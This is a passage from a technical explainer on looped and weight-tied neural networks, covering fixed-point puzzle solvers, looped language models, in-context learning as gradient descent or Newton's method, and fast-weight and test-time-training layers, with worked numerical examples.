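Their last test was on individual examples. In the prefix-sum networks trained from random starts, agreement between the end states largely separated right predictions from wrong ones, so it could serve as a check that needs no labels. It isn't a guarantee, because a path-independent network can still be wrong. For an input of 1, repeatedly applying the block 0.5z + x converges to 2 from every start, even if the right answer is 3.

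### Puzzles, basins and wrong attractors

Recent recursive puzzle solvers apply the same idea to harder problems. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) updates two states at different rates, and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one small network to refine both a hidden state and the current answer. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) tested which ingredients of such a model matter on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles.

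An ordinary network of 42 different blocks and 105.6 million parameters solved 93.8% of the training puzzles but 2.6% of the test puzzles, so it had mostly memorized. A network that applied two blocks 21 times, with 5 million parameters, fitted the training set about equally well and solved 32.6% of the test puzzles. Running this network for 16 times as many steps, with a loss and a weight update after each segment, raised the test score to 74.7%. Separate fast and slow states, as in HRM, added less than two points. Letting the model stop early on solved puzzles during training raised the test score to 84.8%.

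Huang and colleagues then trained from random starting states and added a little noise at each step. At test time, their Equilibrium Reasoner can take more steps, or restart from many random states and choose among the results. The mazes here are from Maze-Unique, where each maze has exactly one solution.

| Steps | Restarts | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 86.4% | 82.2% |
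| 64 | 1 | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| 64 | 128 | 99.8% | 93.0% |

Each step is about 42 layers deep, and training never used more than 16 steps. On a smaller Sudoku set, accuracy rose from 84.3% at 16 steps to 90.9% at 64, 94.6% at 256 and 96.1% at 1,024. The first two fourfold increases in steps each removed about 40% of the remaining errors, and the last removed 28%.

A fully path-independent model wouldn't gain from restarts as this one did. Most of the puzzles that a single 64-step run failed must have had some starting states that led to the solution within 64 steps and others that didn't. Huang and colleagues describe the starts that fail as falling into spurious attractors, stable end states that decode to wrong answers. The two-pattern Hopfield network behaves the same way. If 0.9575 is the right answer, a start at −0.1 leads to −0.9575 however long the network runs.

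More steps therefore help a run that is in the right basin but hasn't settled yet. They don't change the answer of a run that has settled, whether it is right or wrong, and they can make the answer worse when the state only passes through the right one, as in the second parity rule. Restarts help when a right basin exists but the first run missed it. Even if that basin captures only 2% of starting states, at least one of 128 restarts will land in it about 92% of the time.

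The model must then pick out the successful run without knowing the answer. A majority vote would miss a correct answer reached from only 2% of starts. Huang and colleagues instead chose the run whose state changed least over its last few steps. For a TRM without their training changes, this could do worse than a majority vote, because some of the runs that changed least had settled on wrong answers. After training from random starts, this method did as well as a majority vote or better for the same number of restarts. Across budgets, smaller state changes also went with fewer errors. Whether convergence is a sign of correctness therefore depends on how the model was trained.

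### Stopping when the state stops changing

If settled states tend to be right, a network could stop when its state stops changing. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model, FPRM, built on this principle. It repeats one group of transformer layers, without separate fast and slow states. Each layer normalizes only its own input, which would let the running state grow without limit, so learned factors below 1 shrink the state within the layers and between repetitions.

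On some inputs the state circled the fixed point instead of reaching it. The remedy is to take smaller steps, as with the block −3z + 1. Taking only a fraction η of each step replaces f(z) with

η f(z) + (1 − η) z,

which has the same fixed points. If every eigenvalue of the Jacobian at the fixed point has a real part below 1, a small enough η makes nearby states converge. FPRM reduces η whenever the state stops getting closer to a fixed point, and stops when the relative change falls below a threshold or η becomes very small.

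The table gives the scores that Movahedi and colleagues list. In the two ARC-AGI benchmarks, a model must infer from a few examples how to transform a coloured grid.

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Equilibrium Reasoner | 7 million | 93.0% | – | – | – |
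| FPRM | 7 million | 94.2% | 87.0% | 47.5% | 6.2% |

Scores for the same model vary a lot between studies, so small gaps in this table mean little. TRM scores 74.7% on Sudoku-Extreme here and 84.8% in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Movahedi and colleagues tried to reproduce the 27-million-parameter Attractor Model and got 71.4% on Sudoku-Extreme, well below the 91.4% that Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad reported.

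FPRM's use of extra steps is clearer on a task with an exact measure of difficulty. The model reads a list of rearrangements of five objects and must work out the result of applying them in order. Movahedi and colleagues trained on lists of 32 and tested on lists of 128. With one family of rearrangements, FPRM reached 98.1% accuracy and TRM 45.8%. Adding a layer that mixes neighbouring positions raised TRM's accuracy to 91.4%, but it fell to 65.3% when TRM used its learned stopping rule. The number of steps FPRM took grew smoothly with the length of the list. On Sudoku, FPRM's accuracy also rose when it ran beyond its training depth, and then levelled off.

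A small change in the state doesn't always mean that the state is close to where it will settle. If each step closes only 1% of the remaining distance, a step of length 0.1 leaves a distance of 9.9. In some of Movahedi and colleagues' tests, FPRM stopped once the change fell to a tenth of the state's largest entry, a fairly loose criterion. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, found that FPRM had a wrong answer at 8.9% of its stops on Sudoku-Extreme.

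The opposite error is to keep going after the answer is settled. Park and Rusch trace this to oscillations that die away slowly. A two-number example shows the mechanism:

u → −0.99u, e → 0.5e + u.

Without u, e would halve at every step and be below a thousandth of its starting value after ten. With u feeding into it, e soon becomes about −0.67 times u, flips sign at every step and takes hundreds of steps to die away. One slowly decaying oscillation can therefore make the rest of the state settle slowly.

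In an experiment on FPRM and HRM, the slowest oscillating component was isolated once the state was close to a fixed point that decoded to the right solution. All, half or none of that component was kept, and the unmodified network continued from there. Its later behaviour closely matched the linear prediction, and removing the component made the state settle sooner without changing the decoded answer. But suppressing the oscillation in FPRM from early on, before the answer had stabilized, reduced accuracy. Oscillation can therefore be part of the computation early on, even if it only delays settling near the end.

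The Quotient Recurrent Reasoner represents each token's state as complex numbers and is built so that rotating all of a token's numbers by the same angle never changes the output. Its stopping test ignores such rotations. On Sudoku-Extreme, it stopped after a median of 27 steps, compared with 122 for FPRM, and only 0.1% of its stops were wrong. It had not stopped after 35,000 steps on 2% of puzzles. On Maze-Unique, however, it took a median of 42 steps, compared with 36 for FPRM, with similar error rates.

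### The same puzzles with 18 parameters

These puzzles may be a poor guide to whether longer computation solves harder problems in general. In the 1980s, Hopfield and Tank designed energies by hand whose low points solved constraint problems. Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, returned to this idea but learned the energy from solved puzzles. The energy adds up a learned penalty for every pair of cells, which depends on the values in the two cells. To solve a new puzzle, their procedure holds the given cells fixed, fills in the others and changes one cell at a time, mostly towards lower energy. A little randomness lets it escape from low points that are not solutions.

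This model solved 99.996% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles after 42 milliseconds of training on one GPU. Its learned costs penalize equal digits in exactly the 810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or box, although nobody gave it these rules. For Maze-Unique, 18 parameters and 132 milliseconds of training were enough to solve every test maze. The learned rule fills in dead ends one cell at a time until only the route remains. It works on any maze without loops, and larger mazes take more moves.

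Low energy is also a better criterion for stopping than a small change in the state. The search stops when the energy is as low as it is for the training solutions, and in Hoover and colleagues' tests it never stopped on a wrong Sudoku board. The stopping rules of five looped models, including HRM, TRM and the Equilibrium Reasoner, stopped on wrong boards in 0.05% to 3.54% of cases. The energy model's median computation rose 22-fold from the easiest puzzles to the hardest.

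Hoover and colleagues warn against using these benchmarks to judge whether looped models scale. With hand-set costs, Sudoku needs only one distinct number and Maze-Unique three, so a high score shows only that a model has learned a few rules about pairs of cells. Their simple energy is also poorly suited to Maze-Hard, where finding the shortest route depends on each cell's distance from the goal, which isn't visible on the board. A version with extra hidden variables learned nearly all of its 1,000 test mazes, but designing it required knowing which hidden quantity was needed. Hoover and colleagues expect the simple form to perform poorly on ARC-AGI.

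The puzzle results do show that a recurrent network can reach correct answers by running for longer. But in these puzzles, a solution is a state that satisfies fixed local constraints, and settling to a low-energy state suits that kind of problem best.

### Choosing moves in Sokoban

Sokoban tests an agent's ability to plan a sequence of actions. The agent pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Guez and colleagues built agents that apply a recurrent module several times before each move. According to *Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026), Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) later found that these agents improve when they take additional steps at test time.

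Rusch and colleagues adapted FPRM to this setting and let the number of loops vary with the position. Their agent stops when its probabilities for the next move barely change from one loop to the next. This test uses the output, so changes in the hidden state that don't alter the decision don't affect it. On a standard set of Sokoban puzzles, the agent solved roughly twice as many as a transformer with 16 times the parameters and no loops. On 20 control tasks, mostly a different kind of problem, the two models did about equally well on average.

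In the puzzles the agent solved, the number of loops rose with the number of pushes still needed. Rusch and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the later pushes of an optimal solution from the hidden state, and the classifiers became more accurate from loop to loop. This is consistent with the agent forming a plan during the extra computation, though the classifiers could also improve because the state becomes easier to read.

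### Looped language models

A looped transformer applies the same group of layers several times. Recent language models of this type include Huginn (Geiping and colleagues, 2025), Ouro, which loops its entire stack of layers, and Parcae, which loops only the middle ones. Other researchers have added loops to existing Llama models. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran one model of each kind for up to 128 loops on grade-school mathematics problems and compared each layer's state in each loop with its state in the last loop.

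In Huginn, Parcae and the looped Llama, the state after each layer quickly approached its own value and stayed there, while Ouro's states kept drifting. Each state's distance to its value at the last loop has to reach zero eventually, so the evidence for settling is how early that distance flattened. Where the states settle, the model cycles through separate fixed points, one after each layer. The two alternating layers that drove a number into a cycle between 2/3 and 4/3 have also converged as a pair, because the state after each layer settles at its own value.

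Within each loop, the layers go through much the same stages as those of an ordinary transformer. In the looped Llama, the layers before and after the loop handle the first and last stages, and the loop repeats the middle ones. Ouro has no separate final layers, so the early layers of each later loop turn the state back from a next-token prediction into something less readable, and the later layers turn it into a prediction again. The readable estimate therefore gets worse and then better in every loop instead of improving steadily, even if the prediction at the end of each loop improves.

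### What one more loop does

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether each loop acts as one step of reasoning, using small transformers on a task whose intermediate steps have known answers. The prompt lists, in random order, the links of a closed chain of 16 nodes, and the model must name the node a given number of hops from the start. No training signal identifies the nodes along the way.

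| Learning rate | Four layers looped eight times | 32 different layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 runs succeed | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The looped model has about an eighth of the parameters and learns over a wider range of learning rates, so repetition mainly makes the task easier to learn. Depth still matters, because no model with eight or fewer layers in total solved the task, looped or not. Little is certain about longer problems. On chains of 32 nodes, the looped model learned the first six hops in one of three runs and only the first hop in the other two. The network with 32 different layers learned only the first hop in all three.

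Linear classifiers trained on the hidden states found the intermediate nodes one after another in the looped model. In the successful network without loops, they found none until about layer 26, then all of them within a few layers. Swapping in hidden states from a prompt with a different starting node confirmed that the looped model used the intermediate nodes to reach its answer.

But the number of hops each loop handled depended on the number of loops in training. The models spread the hops over the available loops, so a loop isn't a fixed step of the algorithm. A model that has learned to finish in eight loops may therefore gain nothing from a ninth. Sesodia and colleagues' models also add a different learned vector to the state at each loop, so a model trained with eight loops has no vector for a ninth.

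### Running a language model past its training depth

The looped language models differ in what happens beyond the training range. According to the original studies that Blayney and colleagues cite, Ouro gets worse, while Huginn stays level or improves. Blayney and colleagues link this to whether the state settles. In models such as Parcae, which don't normalize the running state, the update from loop t to the next has the form

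x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e + R,

where e is the embedded input, A and B are matrices, and R stands for the nonlinear part that the layers compute. If the model doesn't feed in the input again, A is the identity, and the linear part carries the old state forward in full. Feeding in the input through a learned projection tends to shrink the old state. In three existing models that researchers had converted to loops, the spectral radius of A was between 0.45 and 0.52. If A simply halves the state, only 0.4% of the starting state survives eight loops by this route, although R can preserve more of it.

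To isolate this factor, they trained small versions of Parcae in which A was a single number ρ, with an average of 8 loops and at most 16. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and perplexity rose when they ran the model beyond 16 loops. With ρ = 0.25, the state stayed bounded, perplexity stayed level, and the layers went through the same stages in every further loop.

The extra loops neither hurt nor helped the stable model. Extra steps helped the puzzle models because many test problems needed more steps than the training budget allowed. Blayney and colleagues measured average text prediction. Most tokens may need few loops, so a small gain on the hardest ones could disappear in the average. Huginn does seem to benefit from more than a handful of loops. Classifiers trained on its hidden states answered science questions much better with each of roughly the first ten loops, then stopped improving.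 Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling so quickly is desirable for reasoning or limits what further loops can add.

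## Can each layer carry out one step of a known optimization algorithm?

A looped model applies one rule repeatedly, but its designers usually don't know what the rule computes. Unrolling avoids this problem by starting from a known algorithm. Each iteration of the algorithm becomes a layer, and training adjusts the layer's parameters.

Gregor and LeCun (2010) did this for sparse coding in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*. Sparse coding describes a signal x as a combination of a few patterns from a dictionary D, using the coefficients z that minimize

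½‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ|z_i|.

A standard algorithm takes a gradient step on the first term, then moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. Both operations fit in one line:

z → shrink(Sz + Bx, θ),

where S = I − ηDᵀD, B = ηDᵀ and θ = ηλ for a step size η. This is a weight-tied layer that reads the input at every step. Gregor and LeCun kept this form, fixed a small number of steps, and trained S, B and θ so that the last state matched the true solution. Their networks needed far fewer steps than the original algorithm for a similar error.

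With a single pattern D = 1, a signal of 3 and λ = 1, the right coefficient is 2. A step size of 0.5 gives 1, 1.5 and 1.75 in its first three steps, while a one-layer network could learn a step size of 1 and output 2 in one step. When many patterns overlap, no such shortcut works for every signal, so training finds values of S and B that work well on typical signals. Those values need not correspond to a gradient step for any dictionary, so the objective explains the layer's form but not necessarily what the trained layer computes.

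Yu and colleagues (2023) applied the same approach to transformers in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*. Their objective rewards token representations that are sparse and that form compact, well-separated groups. In each layer, an attention-like operation approximates a gradient step that compresses the tokens, and a single shrinkage step replaces the MLP. But each layer learns its own weights through ordinary training, so the layers take steps on related but different objectives, and no single energy has to decrease across the whole network.

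### A gradient step inside an attention layer

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) how an attention layer could do this by taking a gradient step on a loss over those examples.

Suppose the prompt holds N examples (x_i, y_i), and the task is to predict y for a new input x_q with a linear model w · x. The loss is

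L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w · x_i − y_i)².

One gradient step from w = 0 with learning rate η gives w = (η/N) Σ y_i x_i, so the prediction for the query is

w · x_q = (η/N) Σ y_i (x_i · x_q).

This is a sum over the examples, with each label y_i weighted in proportion to the similarity between x_i and x_q. Attention also computes a weighted sum, in which each token contributes a value, weighted by the match between its key and the receiving token's query. The construction needs linear attention, which omits the softmax that normally turns the matches into positive weights that sum to 1.

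Each example token holds the pair (x_i, y_i), and the query token holds (x_q, 0). The keys and queries are x, and the values are −y, scaled by η/N. The layer then subtracts w · x_j from the second entry of every token. For an example, this leaves y_j − w · x_j, the error that remains after the gradient step. The next layer can take the next gradient step by applying the same operation to these errors. The query token's second entry accumulates the negative of the prediction, and the readout flips the sign.

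With examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a query of 3 and η/N = 0.1, the layers produce these values:

| State after | Second entry, example (1, 2) | Second entry, example (2, 4) | Second entry, query | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| layer 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| layer 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| layer 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −5.25 | 5.25 |

In layer 1, the sum of y times x is 2 + 8 = 10, so the step sets w to 1. In layer 2, the sum of the remaining errors times x is 1 + 4 = 5, so w rises by 0.5 to 1.5. The predictions approach 6, the correct value of y = 2x at x = 3. Instead of storing w, the network changes the data in a way that has the same effect on the prediction.

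A block can't follow the gradient of a loss whose label it doesn't have. The inner loss avoids this problem because it uses the labels in the prompt, which are available during the forward pass.

The construction also corrects some disturbances but not others. If we skip layer 1, layers 2 and 3 add 3 and 1.5 to the prediction instead of 1.5 and 0.75. The result is 4.5, only 0.75 less than with all three layers, although layer 1 normally adds 3. But if we change only the query's entry by 0.1 after layer 1, the error stays at 0.1 through all later layers. Keys and values come only from the examples, so the query's entry just accumulates updates, like the state of the constant-adding network.

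### What training finds

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained linear attention layers on a stream of new regression problems, each with ten examples of ten numbers.

For a single layer, the trained weights matched the construction after a correction for an arbitrary scale, and averaging the two sets of weights gave a network with the same loss. On inputs larger than those in training, the learned step was too long, and the loss rose in the same way for the trained layer and for gradient descent. When von Oswald and colleagues applied the layer repeatedly, both methods diverged. With every update scaled by 0.75, both lowered the loss steadily for 50 steps. These results are good evidence that the layer learned a rule and not only the right outputs for its training problems.

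The agreement arises because one layer of linear attention can do little that is useful on this kind of problem besides a gradient step. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for such a layer on this kind of problem, the weights with the lowest possible training loss carry out one gradient step.

Deeper networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. The reason is curvature, the rate at which the loss's slope changes along a direction. If the curvature is 10 along one direction and 1 along another, a step short enough for the steep direction makes slow progress in the flat one. The trained networks also transformed the inputs at each layer,

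x_j → x_j − γXXᵀx_j,

where the columns of X are the example inputs. This changes a curvature of λ into λ(1 − γλ)². With γ = 0.05, the curvatures 10 and 1 become 2.5 and 0.90, and their ratio falls from 10 to about 2.8. Von Oswald and colleagues call the combined method GD++.

A layer looped twice matched GD++ with one learning rate and one γ. Five layers with separate weights matched GD++ only when each step had its own learning rate and γ. This match was looser, since averaging the trained and constructed weights raised the loss, and the trained model and GD++ diverged on inputs far from the training range. A ten-step looped model did worse than the five separate layers, so for a fixed number of steps it can be better to vary the update rule between steps.

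Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, explain part of this through preconditioning, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix so that steps can be longer in some directions than in others. They prove that the best single linear layer takes one preconditioned step. For n examples whose d inputs all have variance 1, the best step size is n/(n + d + 1). With 10 inputs, that is 0.48 for 10 examples and 0.90 for 100, so the layer takes a smaller step when it has fewer examples. When the variances differ, the layer takes shorter steps in directions with more variance.

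The result is weaker for several layers. If most entries of the weight matrices are zero, L layers carry out exactly L preconditioned steps. Some points where the gradient of the training loss is zero have weights of this form, but training could end up somewhere else. In experiments with three layers, the weights had the predicted structure and the loss at these points was close to zero.

### Newton's method for the same problem

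The preconditioner that Ahn and colleagues describe comes from the training distribution, so it is the same for every prompt. A second-order method instead uses the curvature of the problem at hand. For linear regression, the exact solution requires the inverse of S = XXᵀ, and Newton's method can approximate that inverse by repeating

M → 2M − MSM.

In the example, S is 1² + 2² = 5, and the estimate of w is 10M. If M starts at 0.1, the predictions for a query of 3 are:

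| Prediction number | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| 4 | 5.625 | 5.977 |
| 5 | 5.813 | 5.9999 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at every step, while Newton's method squares the fraction of the original error that remains. Newton's third, fourth, and fifth predictions are therefore the same as gradient descent's fourth, eighth, and sixteenth.

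In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in a more standard transformer, with 12 layers, softmax attention and MLPs. They trained it on regression problems with 20 inputs and up to 40 examples, fitted a linear readout to each layer, and compared each layer's errors with those of known algorithms. Between layers 3 and 9, each additional layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. Gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match these layers, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of its steps.

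Fitted readouts can make intermediate layers look better than they are, as the tuned lens showed. But fitting readouts doesn't automatically produce improvement from layer to layer, since LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, showed none on the same task.

On problems with uneven curvature, where half the directions had a variance of 100 and the other half a variance of 1, gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. The transformer still closely matched 21 Newton iterations, about as many as on the easy problems.

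Fu and colleagues found that BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive gradients, fits the transformer as well as Newton's method does, so they don't claim that it runs Newton's method specifically. They prove that a transformer with k + 8 layers can carry out k Newton iterations, but 21 iterations would then take 29 layers, and their trained model has 12. The proof also uses a different form of attention. It therefore shows that a transformer can implement such methods, but not how the trained model works. They also cite a later finding that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method by approximating the inverse implicitly, so the distinction between first-order and second-order accounts is partly a matter of terminology.

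*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar existence proof for logistic regression, which predicts a probability. It shows that transformers with linear attention and simple nonlinear layers can approximate second-order methods for this problem.

*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) describes a result by Gatmiry and colleagues that a looped linear transformer, which repeats a single block, can learn multi-step gradient descent on regression problems. The paper's own model has one layer, which writes each new estimate of the weights as a token and reads it back, so the steps run along the sequence instead of through the layers. Without these tokens, one layer can do no better than a single gradient step. The training sequences consist of gradient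 descent's own intermediate estimates, so it isn't surprising that the model learned gradient descent.

### Do pretrained language models do this?

All of these networks were trained on regression problems in a fixed format. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) distinguishes the claim that some weights let a transformer run gradient descent on its prompt from the claim that ordinary training on text produces such weights. The constructions and regression experiments support only the first claim.

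The objection based on weight sparsity is not very strong. In a model with 4,096-dimensional states, the construction's key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, while those of LLaMA 7B are far denser. But a network can store the same quantities along rotated axes, which makes the matrices dense without changing what they compute.

They also point out that gradient descent on a batch of examples ignores their order, while language models are sensitive to it. On a news classification task, LLaMA's predictions varied more with the order of eight examples than those of a model fine-tuned on the same examples. This rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent, but not gradient steps inside the network. Tokens in a language model can't read later ones, so an example's remaining error depends on which examples came before it. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 2) and the same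 step size and query as before, two layers of von Oswald and colleagues' construction with this restriction predict 2.82 in that order and 2.94 in reverse.

Shen and colleagues then gave LLaMA 7B up to eight examples from each of four classification datasets, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, and compared the accuracy and the ten most probable next tokens. The two methods gave consistently different results. Fine-tuning on eight news examples gave an accuracy of 42%, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%.

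Shen and colleagues' results are good evidence against the prominent proposal that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning, as *When Context Sticks* (2026) summarizes it. They are weaker evidence against an inner optimizer, because the experiments fine-tuned either the whole network or one layer's value matrix, while the linear model in von Oswald and colleagues' construction exists only in the hidden states. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search every possible sub-model.

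A model may also recognize a familiar task from the examples without fitting anything, and this requires no iteration. *When Context Sticks* describes a finding by Yin and Steinhardt that few-shot learning in larger models depends mainly on function-vector heads, which are attention heads whose output represents the task.

### Extracting an algorithm from a pretrained model

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, tried to identify the procedure from language models' hidden states. Twelve open models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, predicted the next symbol in sequences from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random and each symbol depends on the current state. The language models' predictions generally approached the best possible ones as the sequences grew longer, but no single known algorithm matched these predictions across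 all 75 versions of the task.

Dai and colleagues proved that a transformer could implement any of the three families of algorithm that remained plausible. They then tested how accurately a fitted linear map could recover each algorithm's intermediate quantities from the states of a 28-layer Qwen model. Next they copied states, or just the relevant part of them, from a run on one sequence into a run on another and checked whether the prediction changed as it would if the model were using that algorithm.

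Quantities that could be read from the model's layers often had no effect on its predictions. In tasks with a slowly changing hidden state and noisy symbols, an estimate of that state could be read from the first few layers, but replacing the whole state at those layers with one from another sequence did not shift the prediction to match. Dai and colleagues could read statistics about pairs of neighbouring symbols in every setting they compared closely, but changing those statistics steered the model only when the latest symbol nearly revealed the hidden state.

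The most effective candidate was a predictor that uses the last few symbols, with weights fitted to the sequence so far. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models use approximations that resemble gradient descent over a limited window. But their candidates of this type include some with weights fitted by online gradient descent and others with weights fitted by ridge regression, which can be solved directly. Finding the fitted weights in a model doesn't show how the model computed them. The experiments also didn't test whether successive layers hold the results of successive iterations.

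Dai and colleagues describe a study by Li and colleagues of language models that track the result of a series of rearrangements. Li's team identified which of two algorithms a model had learned and could influence which one it learned through intermediate training tasks.

### Which evidence would identify an algorithm?

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still treats the question of which algorithm the layers carry out as open. Comparing the network's final answer with each algorithm's can't settle it, because gradient descent, Newton's method and a direct solution all end at the same least-squares answer.

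Even if the prediction at every layer matches a step of a known algorithm, the network may not be running that algorithm. On the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), gradient descent with two steps of size 0.1 and a third of size 0.15 predicts 3, 4.5 and 5.625 at x = 3, and Newton's method makes the same predictions. A network with separate weights in each layer could learn those step sizes. If the examples are instead (1, 2) and (1, 2), the third prediction is 3.31 for gradient descent and 3.54 for Newton's method, because only Newton's method adapts to the prompt's curvature. A useful test therefore needs problems on which the candidate algorithms give different predictions, preferably problems unlike those in training.

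The intermediate quantities should also appear where the algorithm requires them. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the example tokens must hold the remaining errors, 1 and 2, after the first layer. If we restore those entries to their original values of 2 and 4, the next two layers should add 3 and 1.5 to the query's prediction instead of the usual 1.5 and 0.75, although the query's own entry hasn't changed. A network that had already computed its answer at the query token would still add 1.5 and 0.75.

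## What do sequence layers with a built-in optimizer do?

Some designers build an optimizer into a layer, which fixes the layer's algorithm in advance. The layer processes tokens in order, and its state is a set of weights that the optimizer updates as tokens arrive. These updates happen from token to token, not from layer to layer, so they improve the layer's own weights and affect the residual stream only through the output the layer computes with those weights.

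### Weights that change during the forward pass

Fast weights are weights that depend on the input. In systems that Schmidhuber described between 1991 and 1993, a slow network with trained weights reads each input, produces two vectors, and adds their outer product to the weights of a second, fast network. The outer product is a matrix that holds every entry of one vector multiplied by every entry of the other.

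Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016) used fast weights as a temporary memory in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*. *Memory and attention in deep learning* (2021) describes their design. At each step of the sequence, a recurrent network slightly shrinks its fast weight matrix A and adds the outer product of its hidden state with itself. It then computes the next hidden state in a short inner loop, h → f(b + Ah), where b is the usual recurrent input. A and b stay fixed during this loop, so it resembles a weight-tied network that receives the same input at every layer.

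Attention turned out to be closely related. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits Ba and colleagues with showing that attention without normalization is equivalent to the fast weight systems of the 1990s. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, extended the point to linear transformers, which replace the softmax with something cheaper. If each token i supplies a key k_i and a value v_i, the output for a query q without the softmax is

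y = Σ v_i (k_i · q) = (Σ v_i k_iᵀ) q = Wq.

The layer can therefore keep one matrix W, add v_i k_iᵀ to it for each token, and multiply W by q to read from it. This takes the same amount of computation for every token, whereas ordinary attention keeps every earlier key and value, so its computation per token grows with the length of the text.

The disadvantage is that stored values can interfere with each other. Suppose we store the value 2 under the key (1, 0) and the value 4 under (0, 1). Reading with (1, 0) correctly returns 2. If we then store 5 under (0.6, 0.8), reading with (1, 0) returns 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 5. Keys interfere unless they are perpendicular, and a space of d dimensions has at most d perpendicular keys, so a long text has too many keys to avoid interference.

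Schlag and colleagues' remedy was to read before writing. The layer looks up the value that W currently returns for the new key and writes only a share β of the difference:

W → W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ.

This is the delta rule, an error-correcting rule from 1960, and the resulting model is called the Delta Net. Unlike a linear transformer's slow network, the Delta Net's takes the existing fast weights into account when it generates an update (*Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers*, 2021).

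### One gradient step per token

The delta rule is also a gradient step. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) built on this idea in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* with a general design called the test-time training (TTT) layer. Its state is the weights W of a small model f, which can be a matrix or a two-layer network. For each token vector x_t, the layer does three things.

1. It computes a loss. Two trained matrices turn x_t into a key θ_K x_t and a value θ_V x_t, and the loss measures how badly f predicts the value from the key: ℓ(W; x_t) = ‖f(θ_K x_t; W) − θ_V x_t‖². The loss is self-supervised, meaning that the target comes from the token itself and needs no outside label.
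2. It takes a gradient step on the weights: W_t = W_(t−1) − η∇ℓ(W_(t−1); x_t).
3. It reads out an output for this token by giving the updated model a third projection, the query: z_t = f(θ_Q x_t; W_t).

Suppose f multiplies its input by a single number W, which starts at 0, and η is 0.1. The first token has key 1 and value 2. Since f predicts 0, the loss is 4 and the gradient is 2 × (0 − 2) × 1 = −4. The step moves W to 0.4 and lowers the loss on this token to 2.56. The second token has key 2 and value 4. Now f predicts 0.8, the gradient is 2 × (0.8 − 4) × 2 = −12.8, and W moves to 1.68. For a query of 3, the layer then outputs 5.04. Both tokens fit the rule "double the key", so the ideal output is 6.

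These steps are the inner loop. The outer loop is the ordinary training of the whole network to predict the next token, and it sets θ_K, θ_V, θ_Q, the starting weights W_0 and the step size. Because the forward pass contains gradient steps, the outer loop has to compute gradients of gradients.

The outer loop doesn't optimize for a low inner loss in itself. If training set θ_V to zero, W = 0 would give a perfect inner loss and the layer would output nothing useful. We can read the objective of the inner steps from the code instead of inferring it from behaviour, but we can't tell from it which features of a token W learns to predict under the trained projections.

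A layer that takes all its gradients at W_0, with a linear f, W_0 = 0 and η = 1/2, computes exactly linear attention. Its weights are never more than one gradient step from W_0, however long the text is. Sun and colleagues started from this version in a language model with 125 million parameters and changed one thing at a time. The largest gain came from taking a new step after every 16 tokens instead of one step for all 2,048, which lowered perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35. Smaller batches would have helped more, but they are slower because the layer can compute fewer gradients in parallel.

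They also compared TTT models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with a transformer and Mamba, a recurrent model. With 2,000 tokens of context, the linear version of the TTT layer did about as well as both on a standard text collection. On books, the average perplexity of the TTT models kept falling with position up to 32,000 tokens, as the transformer's did, while Mamba's stopped falling after 16,000. The version whose state is a two-layer network made better use of long texts, but it ran much more slowly than its number of operations would suggest.

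### Attention as regression

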